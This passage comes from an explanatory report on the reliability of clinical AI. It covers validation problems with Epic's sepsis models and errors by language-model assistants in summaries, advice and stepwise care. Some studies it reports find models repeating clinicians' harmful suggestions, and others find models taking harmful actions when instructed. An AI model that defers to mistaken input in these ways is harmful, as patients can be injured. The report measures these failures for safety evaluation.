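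Results from other hospitals were similar on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled them and found an AUROC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would produce. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

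#### Before the doctor suspects anything

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well the model worked before clinicians had recognised a possible case. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign of recognition. For each of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

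An invented patient shows why the cut-off matters. Her score is 4, below the alert threshold of 6, when her doctor orders a blood culture. It is 13 when she meets the criteria for sepsis and 45 the next day.

| Scores counted | Invented patient | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 45, caught | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until she meets the sepsis criteria | 13, caught | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
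| Until the criteria or the first order, whichever is earlier | 4, missed | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, because predicting earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from clinicians. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop could come from the harder task, and the remaining 0.06 or so from its dependence on orders.

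The method may also have slightly understated the performance of both models. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of those without it stayed for more than 86 hours, which gave many of them more time to reach a high score. Even allowing for these limitations, the model had very little ability to find patients whom doctors had not already begun to investigate.

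This time Epic responded with outcomes, telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model in different workflows had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. This argument is reasonable, since an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion could still get a busy team to act faster. The evidence for it is mixed, however. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

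The mortality figure is even weaker. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a before-and-after study that identified sepsis by billing codes. During a campaign against sepsis, staff may notice and record milder cases. If a hospital's recorded cases rose from 100 to 160 while deaths stayed at 20, the odds of death would fall by 43% even though no lives had been saved.

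### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it.

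The second version performed better than the first at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients. The second version also depended much less on what clinicians had already noticed. When the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

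The study has a weakness because the alerts were live. An alert could prompt the orders that count towards the sepsis label, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers think this effect was small, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, in which clinicians did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The second version may therefore still get some of its accuracy from clinicians' suspicions.

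By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

The results from the four health systems also show how little a hospital can learn about its own patients from a single AUROC.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC per stay** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Score that gives 60% sensitivity** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
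| **PPV per stay** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **PPV per prediction, next 4 hours** | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| **Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count** | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

#### The same score in different hospitals

To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. The score is not a percentage risk, and each site had trained its own version of the model, so the same score did not mean the same thing at every site. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory's staff would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

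The best threshold can also differ within one health system. At Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients together and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

A hospital that adopts the vendor's suggested threshold takes a similar risk. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two public emergency departments in Houston that used version 1 with Epic's recommended threshold of 6. That threshold flagged 5% of visits in Houston, compared with 18% of stays at Michigan. Sensitivity for sepsis within six hours was 14.7%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Nobody could have predicted these figures from the threshold alone. The threshold also does not fully explain them, since the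 patients were very different from Michigan's and version 1 ranked patients poorly anyway.

The AUROC also depends on which patients are in the test. In the trial at Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The same effect may help explain why MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC of the four. It had the lowest rate of sepsis, and half of its patients left within about five hours. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards needs the result for ward patients.

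#### One result per stay or one per prediction

The two PPV rows in the table describe the same model at the same threshold. The per-stay figure counts each stay once, and an alert is correct if sepsis follows at any later point in the stay. The per-prediction figure counts every score, and a high score is correct only if sepsis begins within the next four hours.

Suppose 100 patients cross the threshold and 20 of them develop sepsis, which is a PPV of 20% per stay. The model produces four scores an hour. Each patient with sepsis has high scores for the 12 hours before onset, or 48 in all, and the last 16 of these fall within four hours of onset. Each of the other 80 patients has high scores for 24 hours, or 96 in all. Then:

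PPV per prediction = (20 × 16) / (20 × 48 + 80 × 96) = 320 / 8,640 ≈ 3.7%

The right figure depends on the decision. A team choosing patients for a watch list can use the PPV per stay, and will watch four to eight people for each one who develops sepsis. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor immediately needs to know how likely a patient with a high score is to develop sepsis in the next few hours. For that period, the researchers estimated 24 to 69 evaluations for each case. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts to reduce the workload, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

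Per-stay testing can also make a model look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 per stay and per prediction on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. There were six false alerts for every true one when measured per stay, and 24 when measured per prediction.

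They attribute the gap partly to how the per-stay method counted false alerts. For a patient with sepsis, the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it left out any false alert earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but these patients had little time to set off a false alert because their median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

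Tuttle and colleagues found a per-prediction AUROC of 0.62, much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found with the same eight-hour window. One likely reason is that the Boston-area hospitals tested Epic's general version without retraining it. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after arrival and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. This test is harder because 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so a model tested on all hours together can gain accuracy just by giving higher scores early on.

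The researchers also simulated a rule that silences alerts for eight hours after each one, which hospitals use to limit how many alerts staff receive. With this rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An early false alert can suppress a later one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital that tests the model without its silencing rule is therefore testing a different system from the one its nurses will use.

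#### Patients the test leaves out

Epic advises hospitals to disregard a patient's scores in the first hour if a complete blood count (red cells, white cells and platelets) is not yet available, because such scores vary too much. The researchers at the four health systems followed this advice, so they excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory.

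The 60% sensitivity applies only to the patients who remained. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% of Emory's. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that their doctors needed no alert. Still, the number of patients without a reliable score depends on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, and a sensitivity that excludes those patients does not reflect this.

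### Faults at installation

Developers often test a model on a research database, which receives its data after a delay and much processing. Once installed, the model has to work with live data, some of which may be late or missing.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the difference for a model that predicts which inpatients at Michigan will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They ran it silently on live data for a year, covering 26,864 stays, and later extracted the same stays from the research database. The AUROC was 0.767 on the live data and 0.783 on the database version. For the previous year's patients, also from the database, it had been 0.778. With these three figures, they could split the total drop into two parts:

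total drop = effect of the new year + effect of live data

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The new year's patients were, if anything, slightly easier to rank, so the live data accounted for the whole drop. The drop was small enough to be due to chance, but for a few patients, over 46 stays, the live score and the database score differed by at least half of the scale. A fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers delayed some of the data that winter, and the model did not run at all on 10 days of the study. Of the 46 stays, 41 included many days on which the system had failed to run.

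Small mismatches between the live data and the research database were common, with 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differing at least once. Differences in medication history mattered most. Replacing the live version with the database version raised the AUROC for the first half of the study from 0.769 to 0.787. New entries took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so the live system had to piece together recent medications from other tables.

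Data entered late can also cause leakage. A nurse may take a patient's pulse at 2 pm and enter it at 6 pm with a time of 2 pm. In a research database, the reading appears to have been available at 3 pm, although it was not yet in the live record. A developer who tests the model's 3 pm prediction with that reading will overestimate how well the model works on the ward.

Mistakes in matching individual fields can do more damage. Dutta and colleagues had to match each of the model's inputs to its local equivalent at Mass General Brigham, and they treated a blank oxygen-delivery field as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. This is sensible if staff always record extra oxygen in that field. But if one ward in a hospital recorded it somewhere else, the same rule would make every patient receiving oxygen on that ward appear to be breathing room air. The software would not report an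 error, because "room air" is a valid entry.

Wrong units can have a similar effect. Laboratories report lactate in either millimoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and a result of 4 in the first unit is 36 in the second. Suppose a simple model expects milligrams, with a weight of 0.033 on lactate, and a patient's other inputs add up to −3. The patient's total score should be about −1.8, but if the model receives 4 instead of 36, the score is about −2.9.

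- **Correct units:** −3 + 0.033 × 36 ≈ −1.8, a risk of 14%
- **Wrong units:** −3 + 0.033 × 4 ≈ −2.9, a risk of 5%

With an alert threshold of 10%, the fault would prevent the alert. If the model instead received numbers nine times too high, staff would get so many alerts that they would probably complain within a day. A fault that lowers scores is harder to notice because staff see no alerts, just as they would if the patients were healthy.

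### Drift

A model that works well when a hospital installs it can get worse as patients, records or medical practice change. This is called *drift*, and it can happen suddenly. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local case to 21% three weeks after it.

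Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone would raise the percentage. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, given how ill many COVID-19 patients were. But they note that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have led to unsuitable treatment.

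Gradual drift is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Of every 100 later patients, about 11 had sepsis. The model missed one more of these than it would have in its original period, and it falsely flagged seven more of the other 89. Staff would be unlikely to notice a change of that size spread over nearly a decade.

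Some models still perform well on later patients. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly, and there was no surge of alerts during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to measurably change how useful the models were for clinical decisions.

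The infection model at Michigan behaved similarly. Its AUROC barely changed between the two years of database records, but its Brier score, a measure of error in the predicted risks, worsened from 0.163 to 0.186. A model's ranking of patients may stay reliable for longer than its calibration, though three hospitals are too few to show that this is generally true.

The German study also could not have shown whether sepsis alerts had started to arrive too late to help, because its labels did not include the time of onset. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified sepsis from discharge codes, which do not record when it began, so they had to count an alert as correct even if it came after onset.

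## What errors do language-model assistants add?

A prediction model produces one number, and a hospital can compare it with what later happened to the patient. A language-model assistant writes whole paragraphs, and one wrong or missing sentence can matter. Its errors have three sources, shown here with the 71-year-old woman who has pneumonia:

- **Training.** The model may have learned outdated treatment advice, or learned to react to details of a patient's description that have no medical importance.
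- **The record.** Her oximeter shows 94% when her true oxygen saturation is 87%. An assistant that writes "oxygen saturation 94%" has summarised the record correctly and is still wrong about her.
- **The writing.** The assistant may state something the record does not support, which *OmitEHR* (2026) defines as a *hallucination*, or leave out something clinically important, an *omission*.

Comparing a summary with the patient's record reveals only errors made in writing the summary. Someone has to take a blood sample to find a false oxygen reading in the record, and test the model on many patients to find a fault that came from its training.

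### Habits learned in training

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, reworded descriptions of patients while trying to keep the medical problem the same. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more colourful or anxious. Doctors and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. With the original wording, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%, judged against the doctors' majority view. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

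Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. The models had probably learned to associate certain wording with certain advice. The other three models tested were MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, and all five now have successors that may be more consistent. The cases were also short descriptions and exam questions, whereas a hospital assistant mostly reads notes written by staff.

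### Hallucinations and omissions in summaries

Published error rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) measured the share of summaries that contained errors. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, summarized 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of its summaries, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out relevant information. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential harm of 0.57 on a scale that goes up to 7.

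Counting sentences gives much lower figures. Asgari and colleagues, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), had clinicians check 12,999 sentences. *CuraView* (2026) gives their results as hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and omissions in 3.45%, and notes that the clinicians classed 44% of the hallucinations as critical. A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor reads a whole summary. If errors were independent, the chance that a 20-sentence summary contained at least one hallucination would be:

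1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

*CuraView* therefore favors counting errors per document. It cites a comparison in which AI-written discharge summaries averaged 2.91 errors and doctors' summaries averaged 1.82. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, the AI's extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, and doctors were just as likely as the AI to write something the notes did not support. Unlike a model that has only the notes, a doctor who has treated the patient may know things that nobody wrote down, so some of the doctors' unsupported statements could have been true.

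With newer models, omission seems to be the larger problem. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on artificial patient records that physicians had validated. The models invented almost nothing, but even with the best instructions they left out 45–62% of the relevant findings when summarising a patient's whole record. Many of these omissions may be harmless, since a useful summary has to leave things out. But omissions can be harder to catch than false statements, because a reader can look up what the summary says but has no particular reason to search for missing findings.

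### Summaries based on a small part of the record

A patient who has been ill for years may have hundreds of notes. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its provider usually charges by the *token*, a fragment of a word. *OmitEHR* notes that health systems now monitor this spending and drop tools that cost more than they are worth. An assistant may therefore give the model only some of the notes, perhaps the most recent ones. The model then writes a fluent summary of those notes, and the doctor cannot tell from it what the others contained.

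In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a study of one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, at a health system with seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this doesn't mean the summaries missed 94% of the information, but a summary based on so few notes could easily omit an important fact.

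Suppose the 71-year-old has 200 notes and the tool reads only 12 recent ones. An unread note from two years ago records that she bled from a stomach ulcer while taking a blood thinner, and that her doctors stopped the drug. The recent notes mention only her atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which many patients take a blood thinner. The tool writes "atrial fibrillation, not on a blood thinner" in its summary. Every word is true, but a doctor who reads it might think someone forgot to prescribe the drug.

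Tools are more likely to miss a fact that staff wrote down only once than one that appears in several notes. If a tool picked 5.8% of notes at random, its chance of including a fact that appears in *k* notes would be about 1 − 0.942ᵏ, or 6% for a fact in one note and 45% for a fact in ten. Real tools do not choose notes at random, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

The study is better known for its hallucination rate, which it measured with an automated detector that splits each summary into small factual statements and checks each one. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. Physicians had checked the detector on 295 statements and agreed with it on 96.95%. Depending on how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed hallucinations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. Those 295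 statements came from only five summaries, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Yesil Science calls the flagged statements "fabricated", which is too strong a word. The 12% figure is a simple rate, in which a slightly wrong date counts as much as an invented diagnosis, so it doesn't measure danger. It also doesn't contradict the near-zero rate in *Synthetic Hospital*, which used different models, cleaner records and a different way of counting. The figure from the seven hospitals is more relevant to a hospital buying this tool, because it comes from real records and the product as installed.

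When the tool in the same study generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors who open the same patient's chart could therefore read different accounts of her illness.

Doctors notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians gave negative feedback on 75 of 208 summaries of real patients. Their complaints included missing information and omissions caused by the token limit. These physicians were deliberately reviewing the tool, so they were probably more alert than a doctor on a busy night shift.

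### Mistakes that spread through later notes

An error in a summary becomes more serious once it enters the record. Suppose an assistant drafts a note for the 71-year-old that lists "possible heart failure", although nothing in her record supports it. Her doctor leaves the phrase in because it is only a possibility, and signs the note. The next day, an assistant draws on that note and lists "heart failure" in the handover summary. A week later, the discharge summary may list it as part of her history. A doctor who checks that summary against recent notes will find the diagnosis there too.

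For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written material to hospital records from before language models existed, then had models summarise the altered records. Tentative diagnoses that the records did not support passed into the new summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them.

It is less clear how often this would harm patients. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and thought only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses were unsupported, so some of the supposed errors were reasonable suggestions. The researchers also have not yet simulated errors building up over several rounds of notes, as would happen during a long hospital stay.

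In a pilot at NYU Langone, junior doctors edited AI-drafted summaries less, but attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in them than in summaries written by doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Uncorrected mistakes become source material for later summaries.

Copying also makes an error harder to correct. In the random-selection example above, a false diagnosis repeated in ten notes would have a 45% chance of reaching the next summary, while a correction written once would have a 6% chance. A hospital that finds such an error has to correct every copy, or make the correction much more prominent than an ordinary note.

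### Advice that leaves out what matters

Omissions are also the most common errors when doctors ask a model what to do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases in which general doctors had asked Stanford specialists for advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated how much good or harm each action would do, and how much harm leaving it out could do. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

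A study with results updated in 2026 compared 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice without further judgement could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools did best. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action, though hospitals would not be choosing between those two options.

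The main score combines *precision*, which falls when a model recommends harmful actions, and *recall*, which falls when it omits necessary ones. Each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether the potential harm is mild, moderate or severe. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm, and four whose omission could cause mild harm. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A model that omits only the four mild-harm actions has a recall of 40/44, or 91%, and one that omits only the severe-harm action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%. If all actions counted equally, the second model would score higher, because it covers six of the seven actions and the first covers three.

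Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised study with 101 US doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, using conventional resources without AI for two, a chat interface to GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the researchers' test in April 2026, though OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But those who used it still scored below the leading models working alone, and they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Plans that combined the doctors' own ideas with everything it suggested would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

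This result has two possible explanations. Doctors may have discarded useful advice, which would mean that human review can introduce omissions as well as catch errors. Or they may have thought some steps too obvious to write down. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The instructions asked for complete plans, which weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

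The cases came from outpatient care and were mostly not urgent, so the percentages do not apply directly to hospital wards. The study also scored written plans and did not follow any patients.

### Mistakes that the clinician supplies

Doctors who ask for a second opinion often include their own. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the answer, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 versions that differed in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each version first received the case alone, then received it with either an expert's reasoning or the reasoning of an invented clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and suggested some harmful next steps. The researchers instructed the model to carry out its own analysis.

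The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this improvement could be copying, because the expert's list contained the right answer. The mistaken reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not measurably change for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

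The models also repeated many of the harmful suggestions. Clinicians had graded each suggestion by the worst harm it could cause.

| Harmful suggestions repeated | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| **GPT-5, high reasoning** | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning** | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

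These percentages appear to count a suggestion if the model repeated it in any of 20 runs, so a single answer would contain fewer. Keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average for potentially fatal ones from 32.1% to 5.3%. But running a model 20 times is expensive, and the method can't remove errors the model makes consistently. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped.

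The differences between the models in the table suggest that this weakness is shrinking. All four have successors, so current rates may be lower. A doctor may mistake the model's answer for independent confirmation. In a hospital, the mistaken opinion may also come from a colleague's note that the assistant has read, without the doctor knowing that the note influenced the answer.

### Unsafe decisions on the way to the right diagnosis

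Most tests of medical AI give a model the whole case and grade the final diagnosis. But hospital patients also need safe care in the days before anyone knows the diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) is an audit that graded each decision leading up to the diagnosis.

The researchers replayed 300 past cases step by step. At each step, the AI system was given only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, not what the doctors had thought or planned. It then listed likely diagnoses and recommended tests, treatment, and whether the patient should stay, move or go home. Raters scored each decision for potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and a score of 2 or more made it *potentially unsafe*. They separately scored whether the decision was clinically acceptable, since a test can be unjustified without being dangerous.

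The audit covered seven systems:

- two large general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- a smaller general model, Gemma-3-27B
- two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B
- two multi-agent systems, in which several copies of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemma-3-27B played specialists and a critic

The researchers gave the cases from a Chinese teaching hospital to all seven systems, and the other cases only to the four they could run on their own computers. GPT-5.6 Sol already has a successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers used to cross-check some of the ratings.

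The table covers only the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

| | Steps per case | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese hospital, 96 cardiology admissions** | 4.8 | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| **US hospital (MIMIC-IV), 96 cardiology admissions** | 5.8 | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| **Teaching cases (ASCENT), 108 cases** | 2.7 | 39.6% | 24.3% |

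The 55.2% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 42.9% to 66.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital's cases, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision.

Moderate risks add up over a stay. At the Chinese hospital, between 23% and 29% of decisions were potentially unsafe, depending on the stage of the stay. If each of the four decisions before the final one carried an independent 25% risk, 68% of stays (1 − 0.75⁴) would include at least one potentially unsafe decision. The measured figure is lower, perhaps because unsafe decisions cluster in difficult cases. The number of steps may also explain part of the difference between the three sources, since the rate was highest in the source whose cases had the most steps.

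Of the failures that physicians identified at the Chinese hospital, 42.0% were omissions of an urgent recommendation, the most common type. Another 15.0% were diagnoses settled on too early. The last decision before discharge was slightly riskier than those at admission.

All these figures are ratings of potential harm in replayed cases, and no patient received the care the systems recommended. Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for human doctors, so the audit cannot show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

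Potential harm is also hard to rate. In a pilot, ten raters with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 errors, and their agreement on which were potentially unsafe was only 0.16 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The main results are more reliable because three raters judged each decision and senior physicians settled large disagreements. An automated judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, about twice the clinicians' 23.5%.

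#### What happened after a correction

The second half of the audit tested whether a person could correct a system after it made an error. The researchers took 150 first errors and continued each case from the same point in several ways. In one, the system received only a message that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, it received an explanation of the problem, the right action and the reason for that action.

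| | Rejection only | Correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| **Error fixed at the next step** | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| **Error fixed, and the next decision defensible and safe** | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| **New potentially unsafe decision within two steps** | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A hospital whose staff can only accept or reject a draft would therefore leave most such errors in place. Explaining the error worked much better, and structured explanations worked about as well as ordinary prose.

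The rise in new problems is harder to interpret. The 10.5-point difference has a confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1, so it could be quite small. Raters found few corrections dangerous in themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems kept following a correction after the facts had changed. For example, a doctor might tell the system on Monday to treat a suspected clot, and it might still recommend treatment after Tuesday's scan showed no clot. Claims that the new evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a full correction and 13% after a rejection, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Either way, anyone who corrects a system should also check its next few decisions.

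### When an agent acts on its own output

In all these studies, the output was text that a person could ignore, but an agent can act on the same text. Suppose the summary that left out the 71-year-old's bleeding ulcer goes to an agent with permission to place orders. A language-model assistant would draft an order for a blood thinner and wait for her doctor, who might remember the ulcer or ask her about it. The agent would place the order itself, and the pharmacist may be the first person able to stop it.

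The action also adds the order to her medication list, so the next summary can correctly include that she is taking a blood thinner for her irregular heartbeat. The original omission has now led to a recorded fact that later software will treat as evidence. The systems in Chen and colleagues' audit similarly received their own earlier decisions, but the patient's results stayed as they had been in real life. An agent's order for the wrong drug would also change her blood test results, and deleting a sentence from the record would not be enough to reverse it.

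Omissions also become harder to catch. If an agent is responsible for ordering follow-up tests and fails to order one, there is no draft for a doctor to question. Review before an action gives someone a chance to intervene, but it can fail. Harmful AI advice got past clinicians in Kenyan clinics, and automation bias can affect even trained doctors.

An agent may also receive a dangerous instruction, for instance from a doctor who has confused two patients or from other software. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes a test of this by a team led from Mount Sinai in New York. The team gave 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 601 cases that required a choice between safe and potentially harmful actions. The share of harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% when the team added a short reminder to verify any request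 that conflicted with safety or refer it to someone senior. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models.

The reminder is easy to add, and it removed about two-fifths of the harmful choices, leaving a rate of 10.1%. Most real instructions are less dangerous than the test ones, and the cases were prepared multiple-choice questions, so this figure doesn't estimate how often an agent in a hospital would cause harm. If real instructions were as dangerous, a 10.1% rate would be far too high for an agent working without supervision. The type of answer also changed at least once in about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, sometimes from safe to harmful. A hospital that tests an instruction once and gets a safe answer can't assume that the agent will refuse it the next time.

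Another option is to have a second model check the first one's output before it is used. Wu and colleagues found that this could improve the advice in their test, especially when the reviewer was a strong model from a different company, which is less likely to make the same mistakes. A weak reviewer could make good advice worse. A reviewer that reads only the same 12 notes would also miss the bleeding ulcer, so it needs access to the rest of the record.

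## Do clinicians stop the errors before patients are harmed?

Hospitals usually make a person the last safeguard. A doctor signs the note, a nurse answers the alert and a pharmacist verifies the order. Sometimes this works, but clinicians also accept wrong answers from the AI and ignore right ones. The most detailed counts of how often this happens come from outpatient clinics in Kenya, where most patients are much less ill than hospital inpatients.

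### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The clearest measurement of it in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

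| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a product that made so many mistakes, but staff using a more accurate one would see errors less often and might be less prepared for them.

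The bias can also affect treatment. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners.

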